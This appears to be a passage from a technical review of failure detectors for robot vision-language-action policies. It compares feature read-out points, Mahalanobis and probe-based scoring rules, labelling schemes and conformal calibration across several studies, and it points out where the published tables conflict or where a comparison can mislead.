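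Reading features at τ = 0 also has a drawback for failure detection, because the expert has not yet produced an action. The features describe how the expert responds to the scene, not the particular movement the robot goes on to make. If the executed action comes from a different noise sample and turns out badly, the features don't reflect that until the next observation.

The evidence for the fixed sample comes from a test on π0.5 with random network distillation as the scoring rule. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.73 over the six real-robot tasks with fixed-noise features, and 0.49 with random noise and features from all flow steps. Failures made up about 43% of these rollouts on average, so 0.49 is only slightly better than chance. The test changed the noise and the flow steps together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

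Fixing the sample makes the result depend on which sample the designer drew. Seligmann and colleagues repeated their tests with three samples on the same rollouts, and the results usually differed little. For π0.5 on a long task in a toy kitchen, however, the Mahalanobis distance had an average area of 0.62 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82. Two other scoring rules on the same features had intervals at least as wide, so the features are the likely cause. Averaging the distance over several fixed samples might help, but each additional sample would require another run of the expert.

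### Separate statistics for each future action

After fixing the noise, Seligmann and colleagues have one vector z_s for each position s in the action chunk, which has 20 positions for π0.5 and 30 for X-VLA on the real robot. Their failure score is

max over s of (z_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (z_s − μ_s),

where μ_s and Σ_s are the mean and covariance at position s in the fine-tuning data, I is the identity matrix and λ is 10⁻⁶. Such a small λ does little to suppress scene details that vary weakly, unless the features are very small in scale.

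Using a single mean and covariance for all positions can hide a failure. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 at the first position and 10 at the last, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. Pooling the two positions gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 26. If the feature takes the value 4 at the first position, its squared distance from that position's mean is 16, which is clearly unusual. Under the pooled statistics, the value 4 scores (4 − 5)² / 26, or 0.04, while an ordinary value of 0 scores 0.96, so the unusual value looks more normal.

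Positions probably differ in this way because distant actions are harder to predict and need different features, as Seligmann and colleagues suggest. In their comparison, using one global mean and covariance instead of separate statistics for each position worsened X-VLA's penalised detection time on a drawer task from 0.19 to 0.24 (lower is better). Separate statistics raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 0.74 to 0.91 over six tasks for X-VLA, and from 0.63 to 0.75 over five tasks for π0.5. The π0.5 average leaves out the sixth task, stacking cups, because the paper gives two conflicting results for it, 0.58 and 0.78, and the 0.78 matches the figure for X-VLA.

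Taking the maximum over positions makes the detector sensitive to a problem at a single position. With 1,024 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance at each position averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. Suppose a failure adds 200 at one of 20 independent positions. The average over positions rises by 10, about one times its standard deviation. The maximum rises from about 1,108 to about 1,224, almost five times its standard deviation. If the failure added 200 at every position, the average would be more sensitive. Real positions are surely correlated, which narrows the gap. The paper's ablations don't cover this choice.

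The detector needs the fine-tuning data but no failed rollouts. Computing the features for one task took about an hour on a fast graphics card, and computing the means and covariances took another three minutes.

### Results for X-VLA and π0.5

Seligmann and colleagues tested the distance on six real-robot tasks. They fine-tuned each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it on familiar and altered layouts. They let every episode run to its time limit, even after a success, so a detector could not recognise failures by their length.

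The penalised detection time counts a missed failure as detected at time 1, the end of the episode. The score is the area under the curve of this time against precision, from a precision equal to the share of failures up to 1. A detector that never raises a useful alarm therefore gets the worst possible score, 1 minus the share of failures, which is the policy's success rate. The table gives this value in brackets. The last column uses a threshold calibrated on 20 successful episodes with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

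| Task and policy | Share of failures | Precision-recall area | Penalised detection time (worst) | Detection rate / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 54% | 0.83 | 0.26 (0.46) | 7% / 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 44% | 0.73 | 0.31 (0.56) | 3% / 0% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 29% | 0.90 | 0.19 (0.71) | 96% / 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 28% | 0.69 | 0.45 (0.72) | 61% / 12% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 47% | 0.78 | 0.33 (0.53) | 44% / 8% |
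| Cups, π0.5 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.52 (0.69) | unclear |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 45% | 1.00 | 0.20 (0.55) | 100% / 7% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.33 (0.47) | 1% / 5% |
| Stack T, X-VLA | 79% | 0.97 | 0.08 (0.21) | 87% / 0% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.10 (0.32) | 53% / 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 66% | 0.98 | 0.11 (0.34) | 89% / 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.28 (0.64) | 24% / 0% |

(The thresholded results for Cups are identical for both policies in every figure, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

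Precision-recall areas are not comparable between policies or tasks with different shares of failures. For X-VLA, the area is 0.97 on Stack T, where chance level is 0.79, and 0.90 on Drawer, where chance level is 0.29. In both cases the detector covers about 86% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The penalised detection times are not comparable either. A value of 0.20 would be excellent on Drawer and almost the worst possible on Stack T.

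The two policies can be compared fairly on Drawer because they failed about equally often there. The distance worked much better for X-VLA (0.90) than for the other policy (0.69), so how well it works depends on the policy for flow-matching models too.

The detection rates vary much more than the areas. On Blocks with X-VLA, an area of 0.83 means that some thresholds would separate many failures from successes, but the calibrated threshold caught only 7% of failures. With 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the largest of the 20 maximum scores, so one success with an unusually high score can make the detector miss most failures. The false-alarm rates are also unreliable. On Stack T, X-VLA succeeded in about 22 of 104 rollouts, which left only one or two successes for measuring false alarms after calibration.

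Most of the real-robot failures came from altered layouts, where the policies usually failed, so a detector that only recognised a new layout would have done well. Seligmann and colleagues do not report false alarms separately for the successes in altered layouts, which would show how often harmless changes trigger an alarm.

Their tests on LIBERO-Plus are more informative on this point, since the policies often succeed in its altered scenes. Each of the four task suites has about 2,400 rollouts. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published precision, recall and success rates.

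| Suite | X-VLA: failures / area | X-VLA: detection / false alarms | π0.5: failures / area | π0.5: detection / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 37% / 0.90 | 100% / 1% | 12% / 0.43 | 31% / 6% |
| Spatial | 33% / 0.85 | 100% / 7% | 10% / 0.67 | 44% / 5% |
| Goal | 34% / 0.87 | 100% / 6% | 21% / 0.78 | 20% / 4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 41% / 0.86 | 100% / 2% | 23% / 0.70 | 27% / 6% |

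False alarms stayed near the target because the calibration and test rollouts came from the same mixture of altered scenes. Detection was much better for X-VLA, with an average area of 0.87, than for π0.5, with 0.64. Part of this gap comes from the policies' different shares of failures, which change the score expected by chance. A real difference remains after accounting for this, since X-VLA covers about 80% of the range from chance to a perfect score and π0.5 covers about 58%. This is probably because π0.5 succeeds in 77 to 90% of these scenes, so unfamiliar features are a poor sign that it will fail.

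X-VLA's detection rates of 100% are hard to reconcile with its areas. On the Object suite, the detector caught every failure with a precision of 98%, which should give an area close to 1. An area of 0.90 would require almost all the false alarms to score higher than the failures. The thresholded results come from one noise sample and the areas from three, but the areas vary too little between samples to explain the difference.

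### Failures with ordinary features

Seligmann and colleagues found that the distance works well when the policy repeats an action endlessly or falls back on default movements that don't fit the situation. They also note that the detector may miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and actions can both look normal. Adding their measure of disagreement between action chunks raised the average area on LIBERO-Plus from 0.87 to 0.94 for X-VLA and from 0.64 to 0.72 for π0.5, but it doesn't help with these failures, because a confident policy doesn't change its plan.

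The training probably makes confident stops especially hard to detect. The policies learned to return to a home position after finishing a task and stay there, so motionless robots are common in the reference data. If the robot goes home with the task undone, the features just before the action may mostly reflect the decision to stay still. Carrying out the wrong instruction is a similar case, because a robot that puts the yellow cup in the mixer instead of the lilac one makes a movement it learned from correct demonstrations.

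Last-layer features can still contain signs of a confident mistake. In two examples from *SAFE*, OpenVLA and the SimplerEnv version of π0 missed their grasp but went on to the placing movement as if they held the object. The LSTM probe raised an alarm both times, although neither task was in its training data. However, the probe was trained on failed rollouts, and two chosen examples don't give a detection rate. To detect failures with normal features and actions, Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is doing the task, although they left this out of their own detector because such models are slow.

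## Separating the effect of the features from the effect of the detector

The LSTM probe in *SAFE* raised an alarm after both of those missed grasps, but it had been trained on examples of failed rollouts. A distance score on the same features might not have detected them. A comparison of read-out points has to separate the information in the features from how well a particular detector uses it, but most published comparisons change the features and the detector at once.

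### Eight scoring rules on the same features

*SAFE* tested eight scoring rules on last-layer features from the same policies. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the four simulated benchmarks, and separately for the Franka arm. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The clustering rule reduces the features to between 32 and 128 principal components, groups the reference vectors into clusters, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

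| Scoring rule | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Franka, familiar tasks | Franka, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to cluster centre | 64.4% | 58.4% | 51.9% | 49.9% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 53.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 80.9% | 69.6% | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| LogpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 52.2% |
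| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 81.3% | 73.9% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| LSTM probe | 82.3% | 77.0% | 77.3% | 58.7% |
| MLP probe | 81.4% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 64.2% |

With the read-out point unchanged, the rules range from 58% to 78% on new simulated tasks. The choice of rule matters much less on familiar simulated tasks, where six of the eight are within 3 points of each other.

The spread also depends on the policy, because almost any reasonable rule works when failures are easy to separate. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, whose failures mostly gather in one region of the feature space, every rule except clustering scores between 80 and 85% on new tasks. With OpenVLA, whose failures form scattered clusters, the rules range from 47% for random network distillation to 73% for the MLP probe.

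All eight rules used failed rollouts. The researchers trained random network distillation and LogpZO twice each, once on successes and once on failures, and took the difference between the two scores. The table therefore doesn't show how these rules would rank with only successful rollouts, the situation they were designed for.

In simulation, the researchers tuned the pooling separately for each rule, so the features weren't quite identical. On the Franka arm they gave every rule the same pooled vector, and results on familiar tasks still ranged from 52% to 87%, a wider spread than in simulation. Different pooling is therefore not the main reason the rules' results differ.

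Whether features look better than actions can depend on the detection rule. A detector that only measures how much successive action chunks disagree reached 73.7% on new tasks, averaged over the three simulated benchmarks where it applies. On the same benchmarks, detectors using the policy's features averaged 70.3% with Mahalanobis distance, 75.4% with cosine distance and 78.6% with the LSTM probe.

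Seligmann and colleagues ran a similar check on their fixed-noise features, using only data without failures. Neither random network distillation nor LogpZO achieved a better average penalised detection time than the Mahalanobis distance, although both need extra training. They fine-tuned each policy on the tasks in the test, so this result is closer to the familiar-task columns above, where the simpler distances also do well.

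Of the six detectors that Podolinsky and colleagues tested on their backbone vector, the Mahalanobis distance was the best on familiar skills and the worst on new ones. Someone who judged that backbone layer by Mahalanobis distance would have called it excellent or useless, depending on the test tasks.

### The same probe with different labels

A trained probe also depends on which timesteps its designer labels as failures. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG with four labelling schemes, keeping the features and network the same. The last column of the table gives the average change on LIBERO-X in the share of failures caught in time, their measure of early detection.

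| Scheme | Steps well before the failure | Last 2.4 seconds before it | Steps after it | Early detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything before the failure | failure | failure | left out | reference |
| Short window only | normal | failure | left out | −24% |
| Whole rollout, as in *SAFE* | failure | failure | failure | −27% |
| Short window and everything after | normal | failure | failure | −50% |

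Their explanation is that steps after the failure teach the probe to recognise a failed scene, such as a mug lying on its side, which doesn't help it predict that the mug is about to fall. But the measure gives no credit for late alarms, so it's bound to penalise a probe that learned to recognise the aftermath. The result is therefore little evidence of which scheme eventually finds the most failures. The differences were also much smaller on LIBERO-10, between 1% and 14% on average.

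The size of the effect seems to depend on the rest of the detector too. Podolinsky and colleagues retrained the *SAFE* LSTM as a baseline, using the same vector and also labelling the whole rollout as a failure. It averaged 51% on the LIBERO-X tests, while VLA-TuG averaged 55% with its own labels and 40% with whole-rollout labels. Both are single-layer LSTMs, but they differ in their tuning, their type of threshold and VLA-TuG's extra outputs. These differences accounted for about 11 points when the features and labels were the same.

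Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, changed the labels further. They watched rollouts of three policies on LIBERO-10 frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. If it recovered and finished the task, they also marked the moment of recovery. This kind of labelling is slow, so they trained their detector in two stages:

1. They computed a rough failure label for each timestep from the policy's actions, using the disagreement between successive action chunks and the size of the movements, and trained a small network on the policy's features to predict it.
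2. They picked the rollouts on which this network was least certain, labelled them by hand, and continued training on those labels. The hand-labelled rollouts made up 15% of the training data.

Their ablation gives a range of results for MLPs that use the same π0 features. The table shows ROC-AUC on new tasks, computed per timestep rather than per rollout.

| Training | ROC-AUC per timestep |
| --- | --- |
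| Rough labels from actions only | 30.7% |
| Hand labels only | 61.8% |
| Whole-rollout labels, as in *SAFE* | 76.6% |
| Rough labels, then hand labels on random rollouts | 78.3% |
| Whole-rollout labels, then hand labels on uncertain rollouts | 80.1% |
| Rough labels, then hand labels on uncertain rollouts | 90.5% |

With rough labels alone, the probe is worse than chance, probably because π0 often fails by repeating an unsuccessful grasp. Its action chunks then agree with each other, so a label based on disagreement would mark those steps as normal. The figures are averages over three seeds without a published spread, so small gaps between rows may be noise. The full procedure also didn't always help; on OpenVLA, an MLP scored 63.0% with it and 64.7% with whole-rollout labels. Still, someone who trained a single probe on π0's features and got 62% could easily conclude that those features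 hold little information about failure.

### Elapsed time and task difficulty

*SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the same length so that a detector can't score well just by tracking elapsed time. This works within each task, but the cut length still differs between tasks.

Suppose two tasks have 50 rollouts each. The first is cut at 100 steps and has 10 failures, and the second is cut at 200 steps and has 30. A clock gives every rollout of the second task a higher score than every rollout of the first. Its ROC-AUC is 50% within each task, but 71% over all 100 rollouts together, because most failures come from the second task and most successes from the first.

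A detector that had only learned which tasks were hard would score the same 71%. Learning task difficulty may also partly explain the MLP probe's alarms after the first timestep with π0-FAST. Computing ROC-AUC within each task and then averaging would remove the advantage of knowing which tasks are hard.

By this standard, the Franka results in *SAFE* are the most trustworthy of the set. Each task had as many failures as successes, and all rollouts of a task ran for the same time, so knowing the elapsed time or the task would not help a detector. The MLP probe still reached 87% on familiar tasks, which must come from what happened in the rollouts. Its 64% on new tasks is a more realistic figure than the 78% from simulation.

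Some failures may be impossible for any detector to catch. The researchers also had people mark the time at which they would have stepped in, and on two benchmarks these marks clustered at the end of the rollout, because the robot was on the right track but ran out of time. If a policy has many such failures, its features will look poor.

### Scoring single timesteps

Ma and colleagues label each timestep, which gives a stricter test than one label per rollout. The early part of a failed rollout counts as normal, so a detector gets no credit for giving high scores from the start just because the task is hard. A successful rollout can also contain timesteps labelled as failing, if the robot dropped the object and picked it up again.

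Detectors can rank differently when they score whole rollouts than when they score single timesteps. For π0-FAST on new tasks, LogpZO beat the *SAFE* MLP probe on whole rollouts, 81.1% to 69.5%, but the probe scored higher on single timesteps, 81.9% to 74.5%.

But timestep labels don't remove the clock problem. Suppose successful rollouts last 250 steps, while failed ones go wrong at step 200 and continue to step 500. With equal numbers of each, a clock would have a ROC-AUC of 99% over single timesteps, since nearly all failing steps come later than nearly all normal ones. Ma and colleagues describe no correction for length. Their whole-rollout scores, such as 55 to 78% for the *SAFE* MLP on familiar and new tasks, are far below what a clock would get, so elapsed time probably didn't dominate them. It's harder to tell whether it dominated the timestep scores.

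Deciding when a failure happened also takes judgement. The annotators for *SAFE* marked the failure a few seconds after a robot got stuck. Podolinsky and colleagues, whose labels came from Gemini, checked how much the timing matters by moving every failure time later by 1 second and by 2 seconds. This raised the early-detection scores of all methods, and those of slow detectors more. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's ranking didn't change. On the real robot, VLA-TuG had led by about one point, but the *SAFE* LSTM overtook it after a shift of one second.

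### Which tasks the detector has seen

The Mahalanobis distance's ROC-AUC of 52.8% ± 32.0 on new SimplerEnv tasks comes from three random splits. Given that mean and spread, at least one split must be below 35%. In that split the distance usually scored failures lower than successes, which is worse than chance. Each split has one new task per arm, so the same features could look good or terrible depending on which tasks are drawn.

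A small standard deviation can also mislead. VLA-TuG scores 40.2% on new LIBERO-X tasks, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. But Podolinsky and colleagues held out the same tasks for all three seeds, so this figure reflects variation from training and the choice of familiar rollouts, not from the choice of new tasks. On new skills, where each run holds out a different skill, the standard deviation is 7.0 points.

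The number of training tasks also matters. Ma and colleagues reversed the split in *SAFE*, training on three LIBERO-10 tasks and testing on the other seven, and reran two of its detectors on the same three policies. The table shows ROC-AUC over whole rollouts on the seven test tasks.

| Policy | MLP probe, 7 training tasks | LogpZO, 7 training tasks | MLP probe, 3 training tasks | LogpZO, 3 training tasks |
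| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 73.5% | 52.9% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| π0 | 73.3% | 73.2% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| π0-FAST | 80.4% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The probe leads by 6 points on average with seven training tasks but trails by about 4 with three. LogpZO's scores hardly change for OpenVLA and π0-FAST, while the probe's drop by 19 and 11 points. The number of tasks isn't the only possible cause, because the two teams used separate rollouts and may have implemented the detectors differently. But it is a plausible one, since a probe has to learn from its training tasks which signs of failure carry over to others, and three tasks offer little variety.

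### Choosing a layer without breaking calibration

Tuning is riskier when the designer is also choosing a layer, because it can raise the finished detector's false-alarm rate unnoticed. Suppose a designer runs a detector on each of 32 layers, calibrates each to a 5% false-alarm rate, and stops the robot when any of them raises an alarm. If false alarms in different layers were independent, the robot would stop in 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, of successful rollouts. Real layers share much of their content, so their false alarms overlap and the actual rate would be lower, but the designer can't know how much lower without measuring it.

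The simplest fix is to split the 5% across the 32 layers, which leaves about 0.16% for each. With n calibration successes, the rank rule gives a threshold only if n + 1 ≥ 1/α. For α = 0.05/32, this requires at least 639 successful rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues had 66 to 90 for each LIBERO-X run and 12 to 14 for each run on the real robot.

Calibrating one combined score needs far fewer:

1. On a separate set of successful rollouts, find the mean and standard deviation of each layer's maximum score per rollout.
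2. In each calibration rollout, subtract the layer's mean from its scores and divide by the standard deviation. Keep the largest value over all layers and timesteps.
3. Apply the usual rank rule to these values, one per rollout.

Because the combined maximum is a single score, 19 calibration successes are enough for a 5% target, however strongly the layers are correlated. Without standardisation, the layer with the largest scale would determine nearly every alarm. Standardisation needs its own data because the rollouts used to compute the mean and standard deviation would look slightly more typical than new ones.

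Using the largest score across layers requires a higher threshold. If the standardised maxima were independent and normally distributed, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate would be 1.64 for one layer and 2.95 for the largest of 32. Suppose a failure raises the score in one layer by 3 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others. A detector on that layer would catch it 91% of the time, a detector on any other layer 5% of the time, and the combined detector 54% of the time, whichever layer was affected. The combined detector is a sensible choice for someone with no idea which layer to use. It makes less sense if the good layers perform almost equally well, as in Park and colleagues' sweep of OpenVLA, where they were within about 3 points of each other.

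Another option is to use only the best layer. This is safe if the designer picks the layer with one set of rollouts and calibrates it with another, but using the same successes for both breaks the guarantee. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good and independent, and the designer calibrates each on the same 19 successes, then keeps the one that catches the most failures. That layer will tend to have a threshold that came out low by chance. If its threshold is the lowest of the 32, its false-alarm rate will average about 19% instead of 5%.

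Learn-then-Test, the calibration procedure used by Podolinsky and colleagues, can test many settings on the same data. For each threshold in a fixed list, it uses a binomial test to check whether the calibration rollouts give strong enough evidence that the false-alarm rate is below one target and the early-detection rate is above another. With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold it accepts meets both targets. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

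The method often returned no threshold. With false alarms limited to 15%, it could guarantee an early-detection rate of only 15%, and only in seven of 14 LIBERO-X runs. The measured false-alarm rate was within the limit in all seven of those runs on familiar tasks and in six on new ones. The ordinary conformal threshold was within the limit in eight of 14 runs on familiar tasks and two of 14 on new ones. Part of this gap arises because the method's results leave out the seven harder runs. The ordinary threshold is also only guaranteed to meet the limit on average.

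A designer could also put the layer on the list of settings. Showing with 90% confidence that a threshold has a false-alarm rate below 5% takes 45 successful calibration rollouts with no alarm, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. Testing 32 layers means dividing the 10% risk of error by 32, which raises the number of rollouts to 113. That is a lot for a real robot but feasible in simulation.

### A fair comparison of read-out points

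None of the experiments so far covers the whole range of read-out points, from a generic image encoder to the action head, while keeping everything else fixed. Podolinsky and colleagues released features for 3,180 simulated rollouts with labelled failure times, but from only one backbone layer per policy.

A decisive experiment would run a policy that works from camera images, such as π0.5, without interruption. During each rollout, researchers would record features from every backbone layer, the action expert, and the policy's vision encoder as it was before and after robot training. They would also record the features that CLIP, DINO and a ResNet extract from the same images. Every detector would then score the same rollouts.

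The rest of the detector would have to stay the same too:

- **Scoring rules.** Every read-out point gets the same two rules, a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to successes and a trained probe. One rule isn't enough, because the order of the features may depend on it, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.
- **Pooling and size.** Each source is averaged in the same way and projected at random to the same number of features. For the action expert, the noise sample stays fixed.
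- **Tuning.** Each source gets the same number of trial settings, on rollouts that play no part in calibration or testing.
- **Length.** Every rollout of a task runs for the same time, even after a success.
- **Threshold.** All detectors use a 5% false-alarm target and the same calibration successes. With 19 of these, the actual rate would vary around 5% with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. With 199, this falls to about 1.5 points.

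The test set needs successes and failures in both ordinary and altered scenes, with separate results for each of the four groups. Successes in altered scenes, such as those with a new tablecloth or a lamp switched off, measure false alarms from benign shifts. Failures in ordinary scenes show whether the detector can find a mistake when nothing looks unusual. Combining the groups would produce the same kind of misleading average as in Agia and colleagues' box test.

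The evaluation should include two baselines, one that uses only elapsed time and one that uses only the identity of the task. If either does better than chance, the test still leaks information about which runs fail. Each task should also be held out in turn, with results reported for every task.

Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 70% would take about 290 failures per detector if each were tested on different rollouts, and a 3-point gap would take about 3,000. Scoring the same rollouts with every detector lowers these numbers, because failures that two detectors both catch or both miss add no noise to the difference between their detection rates. Confirming a 3-point gap between neighbouring layers would still take many failures.
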